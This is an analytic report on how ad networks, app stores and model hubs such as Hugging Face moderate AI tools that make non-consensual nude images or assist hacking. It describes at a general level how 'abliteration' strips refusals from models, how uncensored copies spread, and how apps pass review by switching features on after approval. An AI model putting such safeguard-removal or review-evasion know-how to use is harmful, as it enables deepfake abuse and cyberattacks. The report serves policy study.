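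The threshold for action may explain part of this. Reuters reported in November 2025, from internal Meta documents, that the company banned advertisers only when its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices to discourage them. According to the documents, Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, though the company called that figure rough and overly inclusive. The documents covered fraud in general, so they don't show how much of it used AI.

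Suppose a network's software correctly rates each of 1,000 advertisers as 80% likely to be fraudulent. If the network removes only advertisers rated at least 95% likely to be fraudulent, all 1,000 can keep advertising, including about 800 frauds. Lowering the threshold to 75% would remove those frauds, along with about 200 honest businesses. The network would lose revenue from both groups, while the victims bear the cost of the frauds it keeps, so it has a financial reason to set the threshold too high.

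Networks can also make scams worse through ad optimisation, the software that shows each advertisement to the people most likely to respond. Someone who clicks on one fake investment offer may then see more. On 24 September 2026 the FTC asked for public comment on whether to update its impersonation rule or take other action against such practices, as Newsroom America reported. The existing rule covers impersonation of governments and businesses, so it may not cover a fake celebrity who claims to represent neither.

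Identity checks could reduce the number of honest businesses that a lower threshold would hurt. The network could suspend the 1,000 suspects' advertisements until the suspects prove who they are, instead of banning them. Most of the 200 honest businesses could do so, though it would take them time, and many of the frauds could not. The check fails when a scammer uses stolen documents or takes over a verified business's account. The network then has to recognise the fake face in the video.

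## How app stores screen AI apps

Social networks deal with fake nudes after they are made, but app stores can act earlier by refusing to list the apps that make them. Apple and Google both ban these "nudify" apps, but investigators found dozens of them in the two stores in January 2026 and more in April.

### What a store controls

Developers must submit an app for review before it can appear in Apple's store. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require them to give reviewers full access, including a working login and live servers, and to describe each new feature in later versions. Developers also answer questions about the app's content for its age rating, which parental controls rely on. Google told investigators that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings in its store.

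The store then decides where the app appears in search results, which search terms to suggest and which advertisements to accept. It also takes up to 30% of what users pay inside the app. Apple has defended this commission partly by arguing that it pays for safety review, according to 9to5Mac's *Report claims App Store hosts widespread nonconsensual AI undressing apps*. Because of the commission, a store earns money from a nudify app until it removes the app.

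An app store's strongest penalties are removing the app and expelling the developer. Removal stops new downloads, but people who already have the app can usually keep using it as long as the developer's servers run.

### What the rules say

Google's rules are more specific. They ban apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a prank. They also ban images of people who are nude or "minimally clothed" in sexually suggestive poses. Google requires apps with generative AI to block the creation of forbidden content.

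Until October 2026, Apple relied on broader guidelines, which prohibited "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and anything "just plain creepy", and required apps with user-generated content to filter what people post. These rules suit an openly pornographic app better than a photo editor that contains no pornography itself but lets users create it.

Apple then tightened its rules on AI-generated intimate images (Moon, 2026, *Apple updates App Store rules*). *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that the moderation rule now explicitly covers non-consensual intimate images, including those made with AI, and requires apps to prevent and remove them. A new rule, 2.5.19, covers apps that hide their purpose during review and switch on a nudify feature after approval.

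Jenna Sherman of UltraViolet, a feminist campaign group, objects that Apple's policies already prohibited these apps (Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*). That is true of hidden features, which the earlier guidelines banned under threat of expulsion. But the change to the moderation rule probably adds something, because the old version dealt with material that people post to an app, whereas a nudify app can give the picture straight to the user.

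### Two investigations

The Tech Transparency Project, the research arm of the American watchdog group Campaign for Accountability, tested apps in both stores and published the results in January as *Broken Promises* and in April as *Dangerous by Design*.

| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How investigators found the apps | Searches for terms such as "nudify" and "undress", plus a list from CNBC | The top ten results for seven search terms |
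| Nudify apps in Apple's store | 47 | 18 of the 46 apps found |
| Nudify apps on Google Play | 55 | 20 of the 49 apps found |
| Estimated downloads | 705 million | 483 million |
| Estimated lifetime revenue | $117 million | $122 million |
| Removed by Apple | 28 by Apple's count, 27 by the project's | 15 |
| Removed by Google | 31 | 7 |

The investigators used AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. They uploaded a picture of a clothed woman and asked the app to undress her, or asked a face-swap app to put her face on a nude body. They used only free features, but could still count an app that had none if its home screen advertised templates for showing women in little or no clothing. In January, 38 of the apps were in both stores, so the 102 listings were for 64 different apps.

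One of these apps, AI Dress Up, had a nudity detector. It blurred the test picture and showed a warning, but a "tap to view" option revealed the woman naked from the waist up. The app's Polish developer released a stricter Android version on the day it replied to the project.

The April investigation looked at how people find such apps. On Apple's store, the top result for "deepfake" was an advertisement, sold by Apple itself, for an app that put a clothed woman's face into a video of a topless woman. Google Play showed a row of sponsored apps, including one with a template called "AI remove clothes". When the investigators typed "AI NS", Apple's search box suggested "image to video ai nsfw", which led to several more nudify apps. In all, Apple's suggestions led to nine such apps and Google's to two.

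About 40% of the apps in the search results could undress women or show them scantily clad. This is what someone looking for a nudify app would find, so it is weak evidence about AI apps in general. Stores can also intervene in searches fairly easily, because blocking results for "nudify" would hardly affect an ordinary photo editor, whose customers search for other words.

### Removals and replies

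Apple told CNBC in January that it had removed 28 apps and warned the developers of other apps. It later restored two of the 28, according to Bonifield (2026). DreamFace, which had turned a picture of a clothed woman into a video of her dancing topless, disappeared from Apple's store but stayed on Google Play, as Android Authority noted. It was rated for ages 13 and up on Google Play and had been rated for ages 9 and up on Apple's store.

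When the investigators retested DreamFace for the April report, it no longer produced nudes but would still put a woman in a bikini. RemakeFace and Collart had changed in the same way. Public exposure therefore seems to have improved some apps that a store did not remove.

After the April report, Apple removed 15 apps, gave the developers of six others 14 days to fix problems, and found no violations in the remaining seven, according to 9to5Mac's *New report claims App Store search suggestions and ads steered users*. Apple also said it had already blocked many of the search terms and had since blocked more. Google said it had suspended many of the apps and was still investigating. Neither company answered the project's questions about how the apps had passed review.

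In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about eight apps on Apple's store and five on Google Play (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*, 2026). Apple then removed several apps (Pal, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, 2026).

In each of these cases, the store acted after outsiders had tested the apps. Outsiders cannot see the apps that reviewers rejected, so these cases don't prove that review achieves little. Apple says it has proactively rejected many nudify apps. Judging the review process would require knowing how many such apps developers submitted and how many reviewers approved.

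### What the download figures count

The 705 million figure covers all downloads of the apps, and most of the people who downloaded them may never have used them to undress anyone. Many of the apps are general image or video editors. Reface, a face-swap app that the project included, has more than 100 million installs on Android alone, equal to about a seventh of the January total. The investigators did not test it in April because it had no free features, but they saw templates of women in bikinis and on Playboy covers. Reface's lawyer said that Google had investigated the app after the January report and found that it complied fully.

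Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) tested Reface for *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, their study of 155 apps, 70% of which put a face onto a nude body. They tried each app with four pairs of pictures, one each for a light-skinned man, a light-skinned woman, a dark-skinned man and a dark-skinned woman. Reface blocked every pair except the dark-skinned man's. A large part of the download total therefore comes from an app that refused to make nudes of women in a direct test.

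The revenue figures are also a poor guide to abuse, because some apps undressed people for free. In January they came to about 17 cents per download. If each paying customer had spent $20, roughly the price of a week of DreamFace, fewer than 1% of downloads would have led to a payment. Even if only one download in a thousand led to abuse, 705 million downloads would mean 705,000 abusive users, assuming each person downloaded one app.

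Sherman cites a much larger figure, $3.9 billion, from the project's third investigation in the autumn. That total includes Grok, a general chatbot that people pay for mostly for other reasons. The April count left out Grok because the app had blocked the project's attempts to undress women. The increase from $122 million to $3.9 billion therefore does not measure growth in nudify apps.

People also disagree about what a nudify app is. The project counted some apps that would produce a bikini picture but not a nude. The developer of Kindroid, a companion chatbot, replied that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition". That argument is much less convincing when somebody uses an app to put a classmate in a bikini without her consent, though it may be reasonable for a stranger's holiday photo. Google's own rules on minimal clothing also make the developer's position harder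 to defend.

### How an app gets past review

None of the 155 apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested described itself as a nudify app. The researchers found no significant association between whether an app was unsafe and its popularity, advertised uses, terms of service or privacy policy. A reviewer who reads the listing and opens the app will see a face-swap tool for making funny pictures, and has to try a nude picture to find out whether it has a nudity filter.

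Even a careful test can go out of date, because much of an app's behaviour may depend on a server. Of the 98 apps whose privacy policies discussed face data, 81 processed it in the cloud and 17 on the phone. A developer can turn on a strict filter for the review and turn it off the next day without submitting a new version, because the code on the phone stays the same. The developer can also use the server to reveal a menu that was hidden during review. Apple calls this "bait-and-switch" in the statement quoted in Ghanamma's *Apple updates guidelines to ban nudify apps masquerading as regular apps* (2026). Sherman also cites a November Wired investigation that found a network of more than 400 apps that people could use to make deepfakes.

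A developer may not know what their own app can do. An iPhone app called Uncensored AI sent users' pictures to xAI and produced a topless image when the investigators asked for one. Its developer in Tokyo said he "had no idea" that Grok could produce such extreme content. He tightened the moderation settings, renamed the app Chat AI and raised its age rating from 16 to 18.

Daffalla and colleagues recommend that stores regularly test a sample of AI image apps after listing them. This would catch many apps whose developers had removed their filters or never installed any, and it need not cost much. More than half of the unsafe apps charged for face swaps, but the average price was only $5.47. The choice of test pictures matters, because 16 of the apps blocked some pairs of pictures but not others, and 12 of those would have passed a test that used only the woman with light skin. Store staff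 may worry about the legality of testing with nude images, so the researchers want lawmakers to protect good-faith testing with AI-generated nude images. A dishonest developer might still recognise the testers' accounts and show them a filtered version of the app.

The study also found that 59% of the tested apps on Google Play were unsafe, compared with 80% on Apple's store. Google Play already required AI apps to block forbidden content, and the researchers suggest that this rule may explain the difference. But the two stores had different mixes of apps, so the comparison can't show whether the rule was the cause. Even with the rule, 59% is a high failure rate.

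### The calls to remove X and Grok

During the Grok controversy of January 2026, three Democratic senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok. The apps stayed in both stores, and neither company published a reply to the senators.

Apple's account became public in April, when NBC News obtained its letter to the senators. Apple had found that both apps violated its guidelines and had contacted the teams behind them, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. It reviewed their next submissions and decided that X had "substantially resolved" its violations but Grok had not. In the part of the letter quoted by MacTech (2026), Apple says it rejected the Grok update and warned that it could remove the app. It approved a later version after further changes.

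Rejecting an update is a fairly weak penalty for an app like Grok, because the old version stays on people's phones and the images come from xAI's servers. The threat of removal is stronger, since xAI would lose new customers. That threat may have helped, as Grok blocked the investigators' attempts to undress women when they tested it for the April report. But X had announced its own restrictions in January and regulators were investigating, so it is unclear how much Apple contributed. Uncensored AI's topless image also came from Grok, which suggests that the safeguards in xAI's own app did not cover every app that used its model.

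Critics accused the stores of treating rich companies too leniently, according to heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion*. Apple did give some small developers time to fix their apps, so Elon Musk's company was not the only one to get a warning first. But Apple removed 28 lesser-known apps around the time of the January report, while it kept Grok in the store even after finding that an update had failed to fix the violation.

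There is a reasonable case for treating X differently, because removing it would also have affected many people who used it for news and conversation. That case is weaker for the separate Grok app, which Apple could have suspended without removing X. Because Apple kept its warning private, users and other developers also could not see that it was enforcing the rule.

### Ways around the store

A nudify service does not need an app store if it has a website. The customer uploads a photograph through the phone's browser and pays the site directly, so Apple and Google have no app to review or remove. The analytics company Graphika estimated that 24 million people visited undressing websites in September 2023 (Fortune, 2023). In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) found links to 54 commercial nudify applications on Reddit, so people can find these services without searching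 a store.

Android users can also install apps from files downloaded from websites, which is known as sideloading. On iPhones, Apple allows other app marketplaces in the EU and Japan, and in the EU developers can also offer apps from their own websites. Apple still checks these apps, but against a shorter list of rules. Before the October changes, that list included the ban on hidden features but not the ban on pornography. Apple was therefore less likely to reject an app that openly offered to undress people if it was distributed outside the App Store, although the EU now bans nudify systems separately.

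## What model hubs forbid and what they enforce

Model hubs mostly host parts that people can build into many different products, whereas app stores review finished products. Hubs have therefore tended to ban models designed for abuse and tolerate those that are merely capable of it. Hugging Face prohibits non-consensual sexual images and malicious code, but it seems to enforce these rules mostly one model at a time, after somebody complains.

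### How Hugging Face's rules grew

When Hugging Face disabled GPT-4chan in 2022, it had no policy to cite and listed the possible harms instead. The notice on the disabled page, shown in Sonatype's *AI Model Security*, mentioned hate speech, spam, fake news, harassment and defamation. Many ordinary language models could produce all of these, but GPT-4chan's maker had already deployed it on a public forum.

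Hugging Face added a button for flagging models, datasets and discussions. It said it would consider where an item came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. In June 2023 the company updated its content policy. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) presented consent as a core value, applying both to what users see and to how a model represents people.

Hugging Face cited lack of consent as a reason to remove models of real people, but it did so inconsistently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported in 2023 that the company had removed several models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left up similar models of Joe Biden. A co-founder defended one removal by citing a rule against impersonation without consent, which would also have covered the Biden models. In July 2025, a journalist sent the company links to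 models for making sexual deepfakes, and it removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, prompted the next change. It warned Hugging Face that Australians had used models from such hubs to make CSAM, including depictions of real children. In November 2025 it announced that the company had changed its terms to require account holders to take steps to minimise the risk that people will use their uploads to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and does not act, it risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

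This duty depends on what a model can do, whereas most hub rules depend on what its maker intended. Someone who uploads an image editor has to think about sexual images of children, but the duty does not mention intimate images of adults. The policy's phrase "appropriate steps" is also open to interpretation. Filtering the training data would probably count, but a warning on the model's page might not.

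### Sexual content, malicious code and uncensored models

Hugging Face's policy, as archived in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, restricts sexual content used for harassment or created without explicit consent, and any sexual content involving minors. It does not ban pornography as such. GitHub, the code-sharing site, forbids projects that are designed for, promote or suggest using AI to make CSAM, non-consensual intimate imagery or violent extremist propaganda. Civitai openly hosts explicit models. It banned models of real people in May 2025 because of pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

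The two general sites differ more on malicious code. Hugging Face prohibits content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. GitHub lets researchers post malware and working exploits because defenders learn from them, and it assumes that people who post them mean well. It forbids using the site to directly support an unlawful attack, for example by delivering malware to victims. If attackers abuse a research project on a very large scale, GitHub may restrict access to it, usually by putting it behind a login and only for as long as necessary.

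A program that exploits a security flaw would therefore usually be acceptable on GitHub but could break Hugging Face's rule. Either rule is harder to apply to a language model that writes such programs when asked, because the model contains no exploit and its maker may have trained it to write all kinds of software.

Uncensored models fall into this gap. Hugging Face hosts thousands of them, so it evidently does not treat removing safeguards as a violation in itself. Ollama, a program for running language models on a personal computer, added a model openly named Llama 2 Uncensored to its own library in 2023. ModelScope, a hub run by the Chinese company Alibaba, has less freedom over sexual content because Chinese law bans pornography regardless of a hub's terms.

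### What a hub can do about a model

A hub can take several steps short of deleting a model. Under Hugging Face's policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, the company can review a report and then ask the uploader to make changes, stop ranking the item, tag it "Not for All Audiences", restrict interactions, disable access, or suspend or close the account.

The mildest of these can work when the uploader cooperates. In one case, a Hugging Face employee flagged a Space, a small app that visitors can run in a browser, after a private report about pictures in its gallery. Posting as no-mad in *Illegal or restricted content*, the employee asked the owners to remove the offending material or add guardrails, and offered to reinstate the page once they had. The employee also recommended checking users' pictures before displaying them. The company can thus make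 access to a Space conditional on safeguards without a new rule.

Content tags are less dependable, because a tag that warns some people away from sexual material also helps others find it. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for AI Forensics, found that a simple search for demos tagged as not safe for work led to tools for undressing people.

Hubs rely on users to obey licences and on uploaders to screen people through access gates. Nobody can check whether users obey a licence on their own computers, but the hub can still cite a breach when it removes a model. In the Xi Jinping case, the co-founder also argued that making models for political purposes violated the terms of the underlying software. An access gate makes visitors accept conditions before they download the files, and uploaders can use it to screen applicants. But an uploader who wants a harmful model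 to spread has no reason to turn anyone away.

According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, when a user reports a repository and explains the problem, the site opens a public discussion. That suits a broken file or a licensing dispute, but a woman who reports a LoRA of her own face would be drawing attention to what she wants removed. The flagged Space shows that staff also accept private reports, but the reporting option beside each repository is the public one.

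The most systematic check on Hugging Face instead looks for ordinary malware, which model files can carry. Some model files use Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and an attacker can add instructions that run a harmful program when somebody loads the file. Carreira and Quintero, in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, announced continuous scanning of more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories. The scans compare files with the malware database of VirusTotal, a security service.

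Scanning for malware protects the person who downloads a model, but not the people whom that person might harm with it. A model that writes ransomware can pass the scan because its weights contain no ransomware, only numbers that make it likely to produce some on request. Sonatype makes the same point about GPT-4chan, which could be free of malware and still cause harm through what it wrote. The hub can scan millions of files for malicious code, but to find models that would write such code, it has to judge each model's purpose or abilities.

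### A model "for offensive cyber"

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight language model. An account called Audnai had uploaded it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration removes a model's refusals by changing a small part of its internal workings.

Similar models stayed up, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November:

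| Model still on the site | How its uploader described it |
|---|---|
| Another GLM-5.3 version from Audnai | "Abliterated", refusing 7.5% of harmful requests; users must accept conditions |
| A Kimi K3.1 version from Audnai | "Unrestricted" |
| A DeepSeek version from another account | "Abliterated" and "unleashed" for cybersecurity |
| A GLM-5.3 version from dealignai | Built for offensive cybersecurity; produced working keyloggers and ransomware in tests |

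A rule against models designed for hacking can explain some of these decisions. The removed model's name indicated a purpose, whereas Audnai's other GLM-5.3 version was only described as having fewer refusals. If the two behave alike, though, the removal changed little about what people could download except the label. The rule cannot explain why dealignai's version stayed up, because its uploader stated the purpose and boasted of the malware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others. Perhaps nobody had reported the others, or the company was still reviewing them.

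The word "offensive" is also a poor guide to intent in this field. Companies hire testers to break into their systems and find weaknesses to fix, and the testers call this work offensive security. A model that refuses to write an exploit is of little use to them. Under GitHub's approach, all of these models could probably stay up until somebody used the site to support an actual attack.

That approach made sense for individual exploits, because each attacks a flaw that a software company can fix, but a capable model can keep producing new exploits. Anthropic's researchers, whose tests Stokel-Walker cites, found that GLM-5.3 developed working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after they removed its restrictions. The hacking ability was therefore already in the original model. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann,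 who develops a tool for removing refusals, argues that removing them merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

A hub can consider the effect of distributing a model without knowing each user's purpose, though Weidmann is right that one can infer little about what a particular user wants from a missing refusal. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished product to everyone is a different matter. How much that difference matters in practice depends on how many people would be stopped by having to remove the safeguards themselves, and the October removal provides no evidence on that.

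A hub that judges a model's purpose needs to look at more than its title. GitHub's rule on sexual and extremist AI projects mentions how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation says, which sites it links to and what help its maintainers give. If applied to hacking models, that test would have treated dealignai's description as strong evidence, but it would still miss a careful uploader who says nothing about purpose. Hugging Face could go further without rewriting its policy. According to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, it already reserves a right to moderate beyond the listed categories when AI developments create new risks.

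### The audit of Spaces

In a Space, the user can choose a photograph, type an instruction and get a picture back without a powerful computer or technical skill. Spaces generally run on Hugging Face's own servers, so the company has some of the control that OpenAI had over DALL-E 2, although other people write the apps.

Bouchaud and Semenzin examined how much that control was being used. On 25 June 2026 they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories of generative task. For Spaces that produced images or video, they used the language model GLM-5.2 to search the source code for checks on user inputs or outputs. According to a later Senate letter, this part covered nearly 500 Spaces. Only 3%, or about 15, had any check on the output, and none checked the prompts or pictures that users submitted. The output checks mostly relied on the old Stable Diffusion filter for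 explicit images.

The auditors then identified the models behind the leading image-editing Spaces and tested nine of them on an AI-generated picture of a person. They gave each model one short, plain instruction to show the person topless, without using any trick to get around a safeguard. Seven of the nine complied.

For the last part, the auditors put their own image-editing Spaces on the site and recorded what people asked for. These decoys never produced a picture and showed users an error message instead. In a week the auditors collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages and used another language model, Gemma 4, to sort them by content.

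| Requests to the decoy Spaces | Share reported | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | | 1,081 |
| Sexual requests | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Requests to undress or sexualise the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Sexual requests involving a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women were the targets in 95% of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of requests, so a filter built to protect public figures would have missed nearly all of them.

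The auditors also found text on the site that compared undressing services by price, anatomical accuracy and how well they preserved a person's face. This text is much easier to moderate than an image editor because it is ordinary content that a moderator can read before deciding whether to delete it.

### How far the audit's figures hold

The 3% figure covers only safeguards visible in each Space's code. A Space may also use an outside service that filters requests, or a library that applies a filter by default, and neither filter would necessarily appear in the code. The model itself may refuse to draw nudes or may never have learned how. The true share of Spaces with some protection is therefore probably above 3%. The language model could also have misread the code, and the audit gives no error rate for it.

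The test of nine models partly makes up for this, because it examined outputs rather than code and would have revealed a filter hidden in a model. The auditors say they prompted the models behind the Spaces, but the Senate letter and Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, report the result as seven of nine Spaces or tools. The difference matters only if a Space adds a filter that its model lacks, which the code review suggests is rare. The sample was small and consisted of the most prominent editors rather than a random selection, so the result is good evidence that an ordinary visitor could easily find a working tool, but a poor estimate of how many Spaces can undress people.

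Classification errors could also affect the 73%. The auditors checked some of Gemma's decisions by hand but do not say how often it was wrong. Still, about 250 of the 789 requests it labelled as sexual would have to be wrongly labelled for the share to fall below half. The figure for minors is less certain because it comes from about 53 requests and depends on judging age. AI Forensics' follow-up note gives "up to 4.5%" of all requests, or about 49, whereas the audit's percentages work out at 4.9%.

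Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because they did not advertise their decoy Spaces as sexual and a Space that did would attract more such requests. The figure is reasonable as a lower bound for openly sexual Spaces, but doubtful as one for image editing on Hugging Face in general, because the decoys may have attracted an unusual mix of people and requests.

People who want to remove a background can use a well-known editor, while those whose requests an editor has refused have more reason to try an unfamiliar one. The error messages could have inflated the count further. The auditors removed duplicates, but a person who reworded a failed request three times would still count three times. If people with sexual requests tried three wordings each, on average, and everyone else tried one, the 73% of requests would have come from only 47% of the users. The auditors can't check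 this because they recorded no accounts or internet addresses, to protect users' privacy.

However, the decoys may have discouraged some abusers by telling users not to submit personal information or material they had no rights to. On balance, the 73% is a fair description of what the decoys received and a rough guide to what happens elsewhere.

Not all of the 655 requests are confirmed attempts at abuse, either. The auditors say it is unclear how many of the pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated, and some users may have uploaded pictures of themselves. But if only a quarter showed real people who had not consented, a handful of unknown Spaces would still have received more than 160 abusive requests in a week. The case for safeguards in *Unmoderated by Design* therefore holds without the lower-bound claim.

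### The response and an automatic test

On 30 July, two days after the audit came out, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. In the letter, released by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she asked what review a Space underwent before it became public, how many Spaces the company had found that could make non-consensual intimate images, and how many it had removed. She also asked how people could report to the company that someone had used a Space to make such images of them. She requested answers by 20 August. In France, the high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, as Loupia reported.

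According to Hassan's letter, which draws on reporting by WIRED, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform would not be technically possible. Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried, and which technical limits had prevented it.

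The company has a point about live filtering. Each Space is a program that a user wrote, and it can receive and return data in many ways. A general filter would have to find images in the traffic of more than a million programs, some of which might scramble the images on purpose. The filter could also break harmless programs.

But a hub can find out what a Space can do without watching live traffic. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, August 2026) describes a prototype that tests Spaces from the outside. It relies on Gradio, a toolkit for building AI demos that gives most of its apps a standard interface for other programs. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces at the time, 83% (about 46) used Gradio, so software could send requests to them.

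The test has to establish both that the output is sexual and that it still shows the person in the original photograph. Their suggested method for the second part uses face recognition software such as ArcFace, which turns each face into a list of numbers. If *a* is the list for the face in the input and *b* the list for the face in the output, their similarity is

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where the top is the sum of the products of matching numbers and the bottom adjusts for the lengths of the two lists. Similar faces score close to 1. A separate classifier gives the output a score n for sexual content. The system can flag a Space when s and n are both above chosen thresholds. An editor that replaces the woman with a different, invented person would pass, even if the result is nude.

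If the face threshold is too high, the test misses an editor that slightly distorts the face but leaves the victim recognisable to her friends, and if it is too low, the test flags pictures of somebody else. A nudity detector could also miss sexual alterations that leave the woman dressed, such as the degrading ones some users of the decoys asked for. Because the prototype compares two pictures, it does not cover tools that generate pictures of a celebrity from a name alone.

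Bouchaud and Faddoul report that the system found multiple Spaces capable of undressing people. This shows that automatic testing is possible, but we can't tell from their note how well it works, because they do not say how many Spaces the system tested or how often it was wrong. Repeating each test would be an easy way to reduce some misses, since image generators give varying results. If a capable Space returned a nude on 60% of attempts, one test would miss it 40% of the time, but five independent tests would all miss it only about 1% of the time.

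The owners of Spaces could evade such a test in the same ways as app developers, though repeated tests with new pictures would help. Many owners probably don't intend to deceive anyone and simply copied a model into a demo without adding a filter. If their Space failed the test, Hugging Face could ask them to add a safeguard before it is restored, as its staff did with the gallery.

A test of this kind can't determine consent, so it would also flag an editor that an adult uses on her own photographs. A hub that blocked every flagged Space would therefore lose some legitimate uses. That loss seems small for a free public tool that accepts a picture of anyone. It would be more serious if the hub applied the same rule to downloadable models, because their owners couldn't comply by putting a filter around them.

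The company's written rules did not change in the autumn. ConductAtlas, which archives such policies, recorded no new version between 22 August and 21 October. The policy already forbids sexual content made without consent, so the gap the auditors found was mainly in enforcement.

### What Nvidia has promised

Responsibility for that enforcement is about to pass to the chipmaker Nvidia, a much larger company, which announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Under the main commitments reported in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026), Hugging Face is to remain an open platform where developers can choose their own models, software, cloud services and hardware, without having to use Nvidia's chips. Delangue said that the founders and staff would stay and that the site would remain independent and neutral within Nvidia.

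These promises address the competition concern that Nvidia might favour its own products, and none of them covers moderation. A promise that developers can choose their models could be used to argue against moderating uncensored ones, but it does not oblige the site to host everything. Hugging Face already removes some models while describing itself as open.

Nvidia can afford to test popular Spaces and review reports faster. It also gains when more people build with open models, because it has more than 500 models of its own on the site and sells the chips on which people run everyone else's. Neither fact shows what it will do about a model that someone has altered for hacking or a Space that makes fake nude images of strangers.

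## Uncensored language models and their copies

Many of the thousands of uncensored language models on Hugging Face are copies. After someone removes a model's refusals and uploads the result, others often compress it and upload it again, so deleting the first upload usually leaves copies behind.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It counts 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies of them, or about 2.4 copies per original.

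### From maker to application

First, a maker removes a model's refusals and uploads the result to a hub. A redistributor produces quantized copies and uploads them under another account. A registry such as Ollama's library lets people download some of these models by name and run them on their own computers. Finally, a developer builds an application around one, such as a chatbot or a hacking tool, and often publishes the code on GitHub.

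Making uncensored models and copying them are mostly separate activities. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 makers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the makers also redistributed. Most makers (61%) published a single model, whereas three redistributors produced 52% of the copies. The account huihui-ai published 192 originals, and other people made about 1,800 copies of them.

Makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month until late 2025, when a tool that automates making them came out. Afterwards they published about 338 a month. By May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, ten times as many as in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

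The number of applications started to grow before that tool appeared. Developers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, and growth sped up from mid-2025. 10a Labs links the growth to Ollama. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. One model family, Dolphin, powers 499 of the 1,643 applications, mainly because Ollama's library includes it. Ease of installation therefore seems to matter more than the number of models available, although better models could also explain some of the growth.

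Businesses use the same chain. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored model from Dolphin's creator. Redistributors made 73 copies of it, and 77 GitHub projects use either the model or Venice.ai's service. At least one of these projects imitates WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals.

### Would removing three accounts help?

10a Labs describes redistribution as the narrowest point in the chain, where action against a few accounts would affect the most files. Its counts show what removing the three largest would take down:

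| Accounts removed | Copies taken down | Share of the 8,164 copies | Copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 36% | 5,259 |
| mradermacher and Triangle104 | 3,841 | 47% | 4,323 |
| mradermacher, Triangle104 and RichardErkhov | 4,205 | 52% | 3,959 |

Removing the fourth-largest account as well would take down only 218 more copies. Acting against the makers of the original models would be much less efficient, because a hub would have to remove 22 makers to take down 31% of the originals.

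However, taking down half the copies would not remove half the models. If removals were random, a model with three copies would have only about a 14% chance (0.515³) of losing all of them. Even then, the original would still be online, so anyone could compress it again.

The profile and models of Triangle104, one of the three accounts, disappeared from Hugging Face after the data for the study was collected. 10a Labs does not explain why. It reports that further copies of the account's 936 copies remain elsewhere, but not how many. If nothing else has changed, removing the other two accounts now would take down 3,269 of the remaining 7,228 copies, or 45%.

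A choke point also has to be hard to bypass, but compressing a model is routine. Mradermacher runs a partly automated system that takes public requests, and three people run another automated service, tensorblock. Hugging Face itself offers a conversion service, which *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists among the tools people use to compress uncensored models.

New copies would also accumulate quickly. At 338 originals a month and 2.4 copies of each, redistributors would make about 800 copies a month. If other people took over all the work of the three accounts, the 4,205 lost copies would be replaced in a little over five months. If nobody did, and the remaining redistributors kept making their usual share, it would take about eleven months.

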